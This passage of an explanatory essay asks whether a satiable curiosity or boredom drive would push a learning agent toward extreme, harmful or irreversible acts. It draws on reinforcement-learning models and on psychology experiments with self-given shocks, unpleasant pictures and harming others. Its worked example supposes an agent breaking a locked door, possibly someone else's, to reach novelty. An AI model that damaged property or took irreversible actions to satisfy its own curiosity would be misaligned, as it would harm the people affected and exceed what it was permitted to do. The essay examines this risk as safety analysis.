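# Does a satiable curiosity drive still push agents toward drastic novelty?

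## What is a satiable curiosity drive, and why might boredom limit it?

A curiosity drive is a motive to gain information or encounter new things for their own sake. Psychologists study it in people and other animals, and since the early 1990s computer scientists have built versions of it into learning programs, mostly to make them explore. The drive is satiable if it weakens once the agent has had enough, as hunger does after a meal. Satiability could make a curious agent safer, because the agent would have a reason to stop. It could also make the agent more dangerous, if boredom with the familiar pushed it toward extremes. A simulated room illustrates how these two possibilities differ.

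*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) describes a "playroom" built for a program with an eye, a hand and a movable marker. The room holds a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings, which takes fourteen actions for a program starting from scratch. The program needs no outside task. It earns a reward when the light or sound changes in a way it had not predicted, in proportion to 1 minus the probability it had given to the change. The first flicks of the switch therefore bring a large reward, and the program flicks it many more times. As its predictions improve, the reward shrinks and the program moves on to harder things. Singh and colleagues write that the agent gets "bored", using quotation marks because the word refers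 to this fall in reward.

Now suppose the program has mastered everything in the room, including the monkey, so that nothing there rewards it any more. In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) consider this situation for an agent they designed and describe two options. The agent could stop acting, which saves energy, or it could develop new behaviour whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. They pursue the second option because they want a better learner. Someone worried about what the agent might do outside the playroom would want to know much more about both.

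### Curiosity, boredom and novelty

*Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024), a review of the psychology and neuroscience, distinguishes wanting information because it will soon earn a reward from wanting it for its own sake. Only the latter belongs to the curiosity drive as defined above.

A thing is novel to an agent to the extent that the agent's past experience does not contain or predict it, so the same light switch can be novel on Monday and familiar by Friday. Something can also be novel without being informative. Static on a screen almost never repeats, but an agent learns nothing from it. In *Discovering communication*, a robot experiment on how children might discover language, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) therefore gave their robot a motive to avoid both what it already knew and what it could not learn from.

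State boredom is the unpleasant, passing experience of wanting to engage in a satisfying activity but being unable to. Both conditions are necessary, so someone dozing contentedly on a sofa is not bored despite doing nothing. Seiler and Dan compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food relieves, and curiosity to an appetite for a particular dish.

Boredom proneness is a lasting tendency to be bored often and intensely. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022), in *Same Same but Different*, advise against treating it as the sum of many episodes of boredom. Measures of proneness and of boredom in the moment (state boredom) correlate only moderately, and people who score high on proneness do not necessarily get bored sooner in a dull situation. Proneness is fairly consistently associated with gambling and other bad outcomes, while state boredom is not. One explanation that Wolff and colleagues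 report is that the usual questionnaires measure repeated failures to deal with boredom as well as boredom itself. Findings about boredom-prone people therefore may not apply to people who are bored during a laboratory task. Sensation seeking is a separate trait, defined as the desire for varied, new and intense experiences and the willingness to take risks for them.

Drastic novelty is newness reached by acts that are extreme in intensity, harmful or hard to undo. The most drastic acts are irreversible, meaning the agent cannot return to the states it could reach before. The playroom has no drastic novelty, since the light and the music go off as easily as they come on. The legend of Faust is an example of it, in which a bored scholar trades the devil his soul for more knowledge and pleasure.

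### Learning agents and their rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Engineers usually design the reward for one task, such as 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss.

Most such agents count a reward for less the later it comes. The discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. The agent tries to maximise

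r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now, and a steady reward of 1 per step for ever adds up to 10. With γ = 0.99 that endless stream adds up to 100. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, will therefore accept a larger cost today for novelty it expects later.

An intrinsic reward is one the agent receives for a property of its own experience, such as surprise, rather than for doing its task. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a reward for encountering situations with good potential for learning, which designers have measured as novelty, uncertainty, learning progress and much else. An exploration bonus is an intrinsic reward for reaching states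 that are new, rare or poorly predicted. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes methods for shrinking the agent's prediction errors from methods for covering as many states as possible. A simple coverage bonus gives a reward of 1/√n on the nth visit to a place, so the reward falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.71 on the second and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The agent that Yu and colleagues designed shows how boredom can enter the arithmetic. It carries two models of what will happen next. One makes its forecast knowing which action the agent is taking; the other has to forecast without knowing the action. The gap between the forecasts (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) shows how much the action can still reveal. As the uninformed model learns, the gap closes, and the reward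 for a step is the amount by which it closes:

reward = gap before learning − gap after learning.

The reward is zero when there is no gap left to close. Yu and colleagues call this loss of value "devaluation" and treat it as the counterpart of boredom. They included it to prevent fixation, not for safety reasons. An agent that seeks interesting outcomes but never gets bored keeps treating the same outcomes as new and fixates on a handful of them. In their tests, agents with boredom built better models of their surroundings than the other curious agents did.

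### Three meanings of "satiable"

The playroom agent shows local satiation, meaning that its interest in a particular thing falls as that thing becomes familiar. Many designers want this. *Deep Intrinsically Motivated Exploration in Continuous Control* (2022) requires that intrinsic reward fade with repetition, so that the agent moves on to something else. The fading need not be permanent. The playroom agent earns reward for the light again if it encounters the event in a new state.

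Curiosity about one thing can also end all at once. Ady and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a mug whose lettering is partly out of sight; a reader who turns the page to see the other side has no reason to look again. They built an agent that behaves similarly in an 11 by 11 grid. When it visits a particular square, it becomes curious about a randomly chosen target square, and that curiosity ends when it reaches the target. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the target squares gained little lasting value for the agent. The square where its curiosity began gained the most, and the agent took increasingly direct routes back to it, so the attraction of new questions grew even though interest in each answer ended completely. The demonstration is small, since the researchers coded the starting square by hand, but it shows that local satiation can be total while the drive stays strong.

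Satiation of the drive is different because the agent stops wanting any novelty until the drive builds up again. A tourist at the end of a long day may turn down a fourth museum, even one she has never seen, because she has had enough for one day. By the weekend she will want more. Yu and colleagues use the word "homeostatic" for motives that can be satiated and settle into balance. An agent receives a homeostatic reward for bringing an internal need back toward its set point.

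Researchers dispute whether human curiosity works this way. *Piquing Curiosity* describes a family of theories in which people seek information to get rid of uncertainty, but these theories don't easily explain why people look for uncertainty when they have none. Optimal-arousal theories explain this by proposing that people aim for a middle level of stimulation and find too little as unpleasant as too much. If these theories are right, the drive can be satisfied, but leaving it unsatisfied is unpleasant.

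A curiosity drive has a bounded total if there is a limit on all the reward it can ever give, whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent knows that someone has wired its room in one of 1,024 equally likely ways. Its uncertainty is ten bits, equivalent to ten yes-or-no questions, so the expected information from any series of experiments on the wiring is at most ten bits. If the agent gets one point per bit, it can expect at most ten points from the room.

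*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proves something similar for BoMAI, a theoretical agent that needs far too much computation to run on a real computer. BoMAI gets no reward for curiosity, but it explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions, and how often it does so depends on how much information it expects to gain. It starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only finite information to gain. The squares of its exploration probabilities therefore have a finite expected sum, and its exploration dies away. The proof assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's initial hypotheses. The definition of information also matters, because an agent that counted noise as information could find static surprising forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter,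 2013) shows that its purely knowledge-seeking agent does not make this mistake.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two ways to keep the value of information gain finite: start the agent with finite uncertainty, or discount the future. Discounting bounds the total value but doesn't make the drive fade. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 and a steady supply of novelty worth 1 per step values its future at 10 today, and will still value it at 10 a million steps from now. Finite uncertainty bounds the total and also makes the drive fade, because the agent runs out of things to learn.

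### The hope and the worry

The thought that a want is less dangerous if it is easy to fill has some currency in AI safety. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends it for wants other than curiosity, such as an AI system's wish for a high score, while granting that it will not scale indefinitely. Elon Musk has placed his hopes in a drive with no such limit, an AI that is "maximally curious", in the words that Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes. For a satiable curiosity drive, the hopeful argument runs:

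1. The drive weakens as the agent feeds it.
2. A weak drive does not justify costly acts, because the agent pays a cost only when it expects a larger reward.
3. Extreme, harmful and irreversible acts are costly.
4. So a curious agent will stop short of extremes.

The worried argument also begins from something running down:

1. Familiar things lose their value for the agent.
2. The agent must act all the same, since doing nothing is as familiar as everything else.
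3. What remains untried includes the extreme and the irreversible, and makes up more of what is left as the agent uses up milder novelties.
4. So a bored agent will turn, sooner or later, to drastic novelty.

Suppose the playroom agent is behind a locked door. Breaking the door would lose it 5 points, and a new room beyond would normally be worth 50. If the agent has only local satiation, the switch, the bell and the monkey are now worth nothing, but the next room is still worth 50, so the agent breaks the door. If the drive as a whole can fill up, the next room may be worth only 2 after a busy day, so the agent leaves the door shut. After a quiet week, the room is worth 50 again. If the drive instead has a lifetime limit of 60 points, an agent that has already collected 58 can only ever earn 2 more, so it will never break the door. An agent that has collected only 10 can still gain 50, so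 it would break the door.

The first premise of the hope fails if "satiable" means local satiation. It holds for a while if the drive itself fills up. It holds lastingly if uncertainty is finite and the agent has resolved most of it, though perhaps only late in the agent's life. The first premise of the worry is local satiation. One agent can have both local satiation and a drive that fills up, so the hope may describe it soon after the drive fills up and the worry may describe it days later.

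Each argument also depends on an assumption that doesn't follow from any meaning of "satiable". The worry depends on the assumption that the agent must act, but Yu and colleagues allow that an agent with nothing left to learn might do nothing. Schopenhauer, whom Wolff and colleagues quote, thought people could not manage this, because once they have achieved everything, their "idle powers become a burden". The hope depends on the assumption that the agent itself loses something when it acts drastically. If the broken door is someone else's loss and the agent loses nothing, a room worth 2 is reason enough to break it.

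## What is boredom for, and does it say where to go next?

A bored agent will end up at drastic novelty only if boredom makes the current activity less appealing and also leaves extreme options open as the next thing to do, or even favours them. Psychologists who have proposed theories of what boredom is for broadly agree that it gets people to stop what they are doing, but they disagree about what comes next.

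Boredom may only push people away from their present activity, or it may also select the next one, as thirst selects water. If it only pushes, what people do next depends on other things. They might relieve boredom by rotating among a limited set of known activities, such as a crossword, a walk and the radio. They might escalate to ever stronger, stranger or riskier activities. Or they might find something moderately engaging and stay with it until it becomes boring too.

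### Fading emotions

*On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) bases its theory on the fact that emotions fade. For example, a couple are happy on their honeymoon, but the happiness subsides, they grow bored of lounging about with one other person, and they go back to work. In this theory, boredom arises when the emotion a situation produced weakens, whether or not that emotion was pleasant. Boredom itself feels unpleasant, and Bench and Lench expect it to come with less attention to the current task and a faster heartbeat that readies the body for action. They predict that bored people will pursue a new goal.

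Boredom does not pick the next goal in this mechanism. Bench and Lench write that it "does not discriminate the valence" of what comes next, so it could lead to high-stakes gambling as easily as to a good book. They see a benefit in this, because if danger has kept everyone from crossing a violent river, nobody knows what is on the other side. This resembles the worry about drastic novelty, except that Bench and Lench count the crossing partly as an advantage.

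The theory does predict a direction of sorts, because the new goal should contrast with the current state. Someone used to the low arousal of reading might want a hard workout, while someone who has been speeding through traffic might want to sit in a lecture. Over many repetitions, arousal alternates between high and low, with no upward trend. Bench and Lench make an exception for sensation seekers, who may respond to fading arousal by looking for more of it, as when a drug user takes increasing doses. Escalation therefore comes from a trait that some people have, not from boredom alone.

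Bench and Lench had few experiments to draw on when they wrote. They cite a review that found 510 articles on the effects of happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger, while a similar search for boredom found 12. In the more recent *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences*, Dolan (2025) reported three experiments in which bored people were more likely to choose something new, even when it was unpleasant.

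Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, treat this as a novelty account and think it explains only part of boredom. They point out that new things such as experimental art or a foreign language can be meaningless, while a regular family meal is meaningful without being new. Novelty does not always relieve boredom, and some familiar tasks absorb people completely. A constant search for novelty would also be self-defeating, because people would get used to change and neglect things they already know to be good.

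Bench and Lench can answer some of this. Their theory concerns fading emotion rather than newness as such, so a family meal that people still enjoy should not bore them. A lecture in a foreign language may never have stirred any emotion. They also accept that bored people often look for meaning, but see this as one of several ways to change the situation. The weakness of this defence is that it can fit almost any case unless researchers measure the strength of the emotion separately from the boredom.

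### Better things to do

Other theories trace boredom partly to something outside the present activity. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant because the feeling measures an opportunity cost, the benefit lost by not doing something else. *When do we experience effort?* (2026) explains that the brain weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a mental task against those of other operations that could use the same capacities. *Feeling the force* explains that daydreaming is always one of the alternatives. Daydreaming is immediately pleasant, and a demanding task prevents it more completely than an easy one does. If the reward for finishing is fixed, the balance of benefits and drawbacks gets worse the longer the task goes on.

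Applied to boredom, the theory implies that the same dull activity will be more boring when better ones are in sight. In *Rich environments, dull experiences*, Struk, Scholer and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking people to entertain themselves with only their thoughts. They compared 107 people in an empty room with 121 people in a room that held a laptop, a puzzle and other things to do, which participants were told not to touch. Scientific American's *The Boredom Paradox* mentions that participants were randomly assigned, so it is unlikely that the second group was more restless to begin with. The people surrounded by forbidden activities reported more boredom and a stronger desire to engage in something.

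A hidden camera recorded how they responded. According to Danckert, who worked on the study, and Elpidorou, many people in the furnished room broke the rules and used the objects. People in the empty room also ignored instructions; they left their seats and did things such as pace. The push to act was therefore strong enough to make people break a mild rule, but they did whatever was available. Struk stressed in PsyPost's *An empty room can actually be less boring* (2020) that the conditions were highly controlled. Nobody had yet tested, for example, whether having a phone makes a lecture more boring.

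Danckert and Elpidorou offer another explanation of the result. A half-finished Lego puzzle raises people's expectations of being engaged, and sitting beside it then disappoints them. The two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment because the same objects both provide the alternatives and raise the expectations. They suggest manipulating the expectations directly, before people enter the room.

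They also object more broadly to opportunity-cost theories. People complete their tax returns even though almost anything else would be more fun. Effort and fatigue also accompany rising opportunity costs, so these costs alone cannot distinguish boredom. It is also unclear why a high opportunity cost of sitting still should make people give themselves electric shocks, or why boredom-prone people so often fail to act on the signal.

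The tax return is probably the easiest case to answer. The theory predicts that people will feel bored doing it, and most people would agree that they do. A penalty for late filing can outweigh that boredom without removing it. The shocks and the inaction are harder to explain, since in both cases people seem to pass over better options. *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* distinguishes boredom from effort, describing effort as a signal of how demanding an action is and boredom as a signal of how far an activity falls short in information or reward.

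Bored people often don't know what to do next. If the brain had compared the present task with its best alternative, they ought to know, because it would already have found that alternative. The comparison may use only a rough estimate of how good other things are in general. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* (2022) describes something like this, in which boredom lowers the value of the current activity and raises sensitivity to rewards of every kind.

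### When an alternative is worth a look

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, turn the comparison into mathematics. They give each possible action a total value,

total value = Q + VOI

where Q is the discounted reward the agent expects from the action on what it knows now, and VOI is the value of information, meaning the extra reward it can expect later because the action teaches it something. An agent is bored when its current task has a lower total than some other task. Fatigue has a separate explanation in this model. It reflects the value of pausing to work over what one already knows, whereas boredom reflects the value of finding out more from the world. This is a second answer to the objection that opportunity costs do not distinguish boredom from fatigue.

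The value of information is itself a product:

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much the agent expects the new information to improve its choices. Need is how many times it expects to face the same choice again, with later occasions discounted. In simulations, agents explore more in longer games, as people do, because they have more chances to use what they learn.

To show how boredom builds up, Agrawal and colleagues use an agent with two options. One always has a payoff of 1. The other's payoff starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at every step with equal probability. The agent begins with the steady option. After two steps, the chance that the other option's payoff is above 1 is 25%, and after 100 steps it is about 46%. Its average payoff is still 0, but its possible advantage keeps growing. Eventually the expected benefit of checking it exceeds the 1 point the agent gives up on average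 by doing so. If the agent finds a better payoff, it switches. If not, it returns to the steady option and the uncertainty starts to build again.

Under this theory, the same calculation that makes one task boring also ranks the others, so it selects the next activity. Agents usually rotate among tasks, because their knowledge of neglected ones goes out of date and those tasks become interesting again. In the simulations, agents oscillate between tasks.

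How such an agent would treat extreme options depends on how it estimates the value of information. Exact calculation is usually impossible, so Agrawal and colleagues mention a common shortcut:

VOI = √(2 ln n ÷ nᵢ)

where n is the total number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen option i. After 100 choices, an option the agent has used 99 times gets a bonus of 0.3, while one it has tried once gets 3.0. For an option it has never tried, the formula divides by zero, and the bonus is infinite. An agent that followed this rule literally would try everything once, including the acts it could not take back.

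The product of Gain and Need gives the opposite result. If an action takes the agent somewhere it can never return from, the agent will never face the same choice again, so Need is zero and the information has no value for that choice. A lesson that carried over to other situations would still have some value. But this protects the agent from seeking out irreversible actions only because it wants information for later use. A curiosity drive can reward the agent immediately for what it learns from an irreversible action.

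### Too little information

Agrawal and colleagues drew on three experiments from *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, in which Geana and colleagues (2016) propose that people get bored when their surroundings offer little useful information. In the first experiment, participants predicted the next number in a series between 0 and 100. In one version, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so people could learn roughly what to expect. In another, all numbers were equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In the third, the experimenters told people each number in advance. People reported more boredom when their prediction errors were changing less, which suggests that they were bored when they were no longer learning.

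The second experiment let people switch between the three versions. The one with the answers supplied paid best, but people spent the most time on the one with a pattern to learn, giving up money for information. In the third experiment, people played a gambling game knowing which task would follow it. When the later task was more interesting, they found the game more boring, and the more bored they were, the more they explored within it. They could not leave the game early, so exploring did not get them to the better task any sooner. As in the furnished room, an attractive alternative made people restless even though it was out of reach, and they acted on that restlessness using what was available.

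*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (Seiler, Dan and colleagues, 2022) measured the push more directly. Participants chose repeatedly between two buttons, and each choice showed a picture of an ordinary object or played a spoken word. One button always produced the same item, while the other drew from 449 pictures or 300 words. Neither button paid anything. Within a few dozen trials, people were choosing the variable button about 80% of the time.

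After correcting for some people's tendency to favour one side of a screen whatever is on it, Seiler and colleagues still found the preference in two groups of students (49 and 53 people) and, more weakly, in 40 people online. In the second student group, those who reported more boredom also avoided the monotonous button more, with a modest correlation of 0.32. People compared the experience to boredom, which they imagined as unpleasant and low in arousal, rather than to curiosity, which they imagined as pleasant and high in arousal.

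A further experiment, with 148 people, varied how many pictures each button could produce. Seiler and colleagues expected choices to depend on entropy, the average information in each new picture. If all pictures are equally likely, a set of one has an entropy of 0 bits, a set of eight has 3 bits, and a set of 64 has 6 bits. Although both gaps are 3 bits, people preferred eight pictures over one much more strongly than 64 over eight. This is because nobody experiences all of a large set straight away. Someone who has drawn 16 pictures from the 64 has experienced at most 4 bits. When Seiler and colleagues calculated entropy from the pictures each person had seen, the same curve described both kinds of comparison. A model based on this experienced entropy and people's side preferences predicted up to 77% of choices.

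The experiment is good evidence that boredom pushes people away from monotony, but it provides little evidence about where they would go given a free choice, because both buttons were dull and neither offered anything risky. Even the variable button did not relieve boredom. Across 201 participants, average boredom rose from 35 to 91 on a 100-point scale, whatever they chose. Seiler and colleagues conclude that boredom is an undirected push and that curiosity supplies the direction. In their later review, Seiler and Dan argue that nobody can be bored and curious at the same moment, but that boredom can give way to curiosity once the surroundings change.

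Geana's participants preferred clustered numbers to random ones, which have more entropy, so entropy alone cannot determine what people choose. New pictures may hold people's attention because each shows a recognisable object, even if their order contains no pattern. People also differ in how much they take in. *A reduced perception of sensory information is linked with elevated boredom* (2025) found more boredom in people who extracted less information from what they saw or heard, so a scene that seems lively to one person may be monotonous to another.

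None of these information theories gives extremity any value of its own. A dangerous act would attract an agent only if it offered something to learn, and a harmless puzzle that offered as much would attract it equally. The theories predict escalation only if the harmless sources of learning run out.

### A preferred level of engagement

In a simulated air-traffic task, Westgate and Wilson found that people were most bored when the work was very easy or very hard. In their model, which Agrawal and colleagues discuss, boredom depends on attention and meaning. Attention fails when a task demands much more or much less than a person can give, and meaning is the task's relevance to the person's goals. Letting people earn donations to charity made a task less boring without changing the task itself. The cause of boredom narrows down the remedy. A person with too much to handle needs something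 easier, while a person with a pointless task needs a reason to do it, which may not require a new activity.

Danckert and Elpidorou generalise this to a preferred zone of mental engagement, with boredom as one of the signals that a person has left it. The mechanism sets a desired level of engagement, monitors the actual level, and compares the two. The signal determines when the search can end, which a mere push does not, but it does not choose an activity. Almost anything that brings engagement back into the zone will do, including meditation or a detective novel on the beach. The theory therefore predicts a return to moderate engagement, and going far beyond the zone should be as unsatisfying as falling short of it. Danckert and Elpidorou treat people's occasional desire to stretch themselves as a temporary change in the desired level.

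Some neuroscientists model the brain as a system that reduces errors in its own predictions. Taken literally, such a system should stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Danckert and Elpidorou apply their idea to this puzzle, suggesting that boredom depends on how quickly the errors are changing as well as on how large they are. In a dark room there are soon no errors left to reduce, and in pure noise the errors never shrink, so both eventually become boring. An agent whose boredom works this way therefore seems less likely to stop when it has nothing left to learn. Danckert and Elpidorou expect that a robot with such a boredom signal would be a less efficient worker but a more independent learner.

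Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, compare the regulation of engagement to that of body temperature. Engagement has a set point, and boredom prompts people to return to it. They describe a "desire bind", in which a bored person badly wants something to do but wants none of the available options. This fits better with boredom pushing people to act than with boredom selecting what they do next. The account also fits Trudel's (2024) finding, in *Cognitive homeostasis*, that inducing boredom raised a bodily measure of stress.

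The set point for engagement changes with experience, unlike the one for body temperature, and people can act in advance to avoid boredom they expect. Trudel and colleagues use this flexibility to explain boredom proneness. They hypothesize that when someone's standard for an engaging activity rises, fewer activities meet it, and the person is bored more often. The same mechanism could produce escalation if every exciting experience raised the standard for the next one. Even if the hypothesis is right, a rising standard need not lead to danger, since a chess player, for example, can look for stronger opponents.

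## Do people who are made bored choose pain, harm or risk?

Theories of boredom differ on whether it makes extreme acts more attractive. Experimenters have tested this by boring people and then giving them a chance to do something painful, unpleasant, cruel or risky. A good test randomly assigns people to a bored group or a comparison group that is not bored. It also offers a harmless activity, because otherwise bored people can choose only between a bad activity and doing nothing. Some of the best-known experiments lack one or both of these features.

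### Painful shocks

*Just think* (2014), by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, reports 11 studies of people sitting alone with their thoughts. In one, 55 students tried several sensations, including a mild electric shock, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would pay to feel each one again or to avoid it. Each student then sat alone for 15 minutes with instructions to entertain themselves by thinking, and could press a button to feel the shock again. Among the 42 students who had been willing to pay to avoid the shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

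Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather have a shock than be alone with their thoughts. Critics have questioned how common and how painful the shocks were. *Is thinking really aversive?* (Fox, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) points out that 57% of these students never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. One very unusual student pressed it 190 times. The students had rated the shock 4.12 on average, which is only slightly unpleasant on a nine-point scale where 5 is neutral. Most would have paid about $1 of the imaginary $5 to avoid it, according to *Study shows people prefer pain to their own thoughts* (Niranjan, 2014).

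Fox and colleagues also found that participants across the studies rated the time alone as somewhat enjoyable. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy their thoughts and were surprised by the data. A bigger problem with using the shock study as evidence about boredom is that everyone in it had the same dull wait, so there was no less bored group for comparison. The students who shocked themselves did not report more boredom than those who didn't.

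Chantal Nederkoorn and colleagues (2016) added the missing comparison by randomly assigning 69 Dutch students to spend an hour watching a boring film, a sad film or a documentary. The students could give themselves shocks while they watched. According to PsyPost, the boring film was an 83-second clip of table tennis on a loop, so those students saw it more than 40 times. They gave themselves more shocks, and stronger ones, than either of the other groups. The sad film had no such effect, so feeling bad does not by itself explain the shocks.

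This is better evidence than Wilson's that boredom itself can lead people to choose pain. But each group had only about 23 students and, according to a British Psychological Society summary, the sample was non-clinical. The students also had no harmless way to interrupt the table tennis.

In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom*, Havermans, Vancleef and colleagues (2015) asked whether bored people want a reward or just relief from monotony. They ran two experiments, one with chocolate and one with shocks. If bored people want a reward, boredom should increase only the eating, but if they want relief, it should increase the shocks too. Boredom increased both, which fits Bench and Lench's view that boredom does not favour pleasant experiences over unpleasant ones. The result doesn't show that bored people prefer pain, because nobody had to choose between the chocolate and the shocks.

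### Shocks and curiosity

When the researchers asked Wilson's students why they had pressed the button, 14 of 18 mentioned some kind of curiosity or interest in the shock, and only four mentioned boredom. The shock was no longer new to them, because they had felt it before they sat down to think, but somebody who has felt a shock once can still wonder whether it will feel the same again, or how many they can stand.

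Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) studied these motives in four experiments with 254 people, reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. They first found the current that each person called "slightly painful" and raised it by 30%. In the first experiment, 70 people sat alone for 15 minutes with four buttons, which gave the familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Most people tried every kind, although the weakest shock should have been enough if they only wanted a distraction from thinking. Altogether, 89% shocked themselves at least once, with a median of 10 shocks.

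In their second experiment, Eder and colleagues had 59 new participants feel all four kinds of shock before the wait. The proportion who then shocked themselves was 80%, down from 89% in the first experiment, which they took as a sign that the preview had partly satisfied people's curiosity. The evidence for this is weak. Their test appears to treat the 89% as exact, although it came from only 70 people. Allowing for chance in both groups gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.08, so a drop at least this large would happen about one time in 12 even if the preview made no difference. The median number of shocks also rose, from 10 to 22.

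Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing local satiation. If people shocked themselves only to find out what the shocks felt like, the preview should have stopped nearly all of them, but four out of five carried on. However, the result of pressing the random button was still somewhat uncertain.

The third experiment replaced the random button with one that did nothing, and 88% of the 34 participants still shocked themselves. The median number of presses was 13.5 for the weak shock, 7.5 for the familiar shock, 6.5 for the button that did nothing and 5.5 for the strong shock. Participants seem to have wanted some sensation, but not the most intense one available.

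People in the third experiment first pressed a button after 47 seconds, on average. They pressed most in the first few minutes, and their use of every button, including the strong shock, then declined, with no sign of escalation within the 15 minutes. The early burst looks more like curiosity. Boredom usually builds up over a dull wait, so presses driven by boredom alone should have become more frequent.

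In the last experiment, 91 people spent six minutes with a single shock button. The researchers prompted some of them to think pleasant thoughts and others to think unpleasant ones. About 59% shocked themselves, and the kind of thought made no reliable difference. This counts against the idea that people shocked themselves to escape their own thoughts.

Science News' *People will take pain over being left alone with their thoughts* reports that Wilson had suggested a different motive for the men in his study, stronger sensation seeking. Eder and colleagues found no reliable difference between men and women across their four experiments. Boredom had a moderate correlation of 0.31 with the number of shocks in their first experiment, but no significant correlation in the other three. Neither they nor Wilson had a comparison group of people with something interesting to do.

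Eder told PsyPost (2022) that the design was good for testing whether people wanted to escape from thinking but not ideal for testing curiosity. He also wondered what motivated the few people who shocked themselves at very high rates. One person in the second experiment pressed the buttons 605 times, about 40 times a minute, and it is hard to see what they could still have been learning.

Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) provide clearer evidence that curiosity can lead people to accept pain. In their experiment, as Eder and colleagues describe it, people could pass the time by clicking prank pens. Some pens were certain to give a shock, some were certain not to, and others might do either. People clicked the uncertain pens most. They also clicked the pens that were certain to shock them, but much less often. Lau and colleagues (2020) also found that people would risk electric shocks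 to learn something.

In these cases people accept the shock to get information. Hsee and Ruan's participants may also have been bored, since they were clicking pens to pass the time, but boredom can't easily explain why they preferred the uncertain pens to the safe ones.

### Unpleasant pictures

Bench and Lench tested their own theory with pictures, which are easier to match for novelty than shocks. In the first of three experiments, 55 students looked at neutral pictures repeatedly, then chose between seeing more of the same kind and seeing a new set that included cockroaches and dirty dishes. Dolan reports that more than half chose the unpleasant set, and that students who felt more bored were more likely to choose it. The unpleasant set was the only new one, so this result doesn't show that they wanted anything unpleasant.

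The second experiment fixed this problem by making both options new. Bench and Lench randomly assigned 150 people to see neutral pictures repeated for about 12 minutes or with little or no repetition. Everyone then chose between a new neutral set and a new unpleasant set. The more bored group chose the unpleasant set more often and reported a stronger desire for novelty, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. This is some of the best evidence that bored people will pass over a harmless alternative, although the unpleasant set may have seemed newer because it differed from the earlier pictures in mood as well as content.

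In the third experiment, 145 people became bored with either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. They could then choose a more pleasant set, a more unpleasant set, a neutral set or one similar to what they had just seen. More than 70% chose something different, but people choosing at random would have done so 75% of the time, because three of the four sets were different.

People bored by pleasant pictures often chose unpleasant ones, and people bored by unpleasant pictures tended to choose pleasant ones. This fits the alternation that Bench and Lench's theory predicts. But Bench and Lench recorded only one choice per person and did not check whether it made anyone less bored. Most participants were college students. Looking at an unpleasant picture, such as one of a cockroach, for a few seconds also does no lasting harm.

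Bench and Lench published these experiments in the journal *Emotion* in 2019. Two articles in autumn 2025, Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?* and one by Dolan a month later, made them look recent but add no new evidence. *Feeling bored?* doesn't mention when the experiments first appeared.

### Harm to other people

Hurting somebody else can relieve monotony without hurting the bored person. In the last four of the nine studies in *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, with 4,097 people in total, Pfattheicher, Lazarevic and colleagues (2021) induced boredom and gave participants the chance to kill worms or destroy other participants' pay. Boredom increased both the destruction of pay and the killing of worms, which is the only act in any of these experiments that the victim could not recover from.

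The effect depended on what else people could do. In Study 7, participants watching a boring video could raise or lower another person's pay. Boredom made them crueller only if they scored high on sadism, a lasting tendency to enjoy hurting others. In Studies 8 and 9, participants had no such alternative, and boredom increased cruelty even among those who scored low. A desire for excitement and novelty statistically explained part of the effect. So for most people, harming someone may have been attractive mainly because it was something to do.

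The differences were small. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups, was about 0.2 in Studies 7 and 8. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen bored person would behave more cruelly than a randomly chosen comparison person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Pfattheicher then joined a larger and stricter test, reported in *On the relation between boredom and social behavior* (Müller-Boysen, Pirla and Pfattheicher, 2025). The journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. They recruited people online in Britain and kept 3,568 for the main analysis. Half watched a stone for five minutes, while the other half watched two magicians perform tricks.

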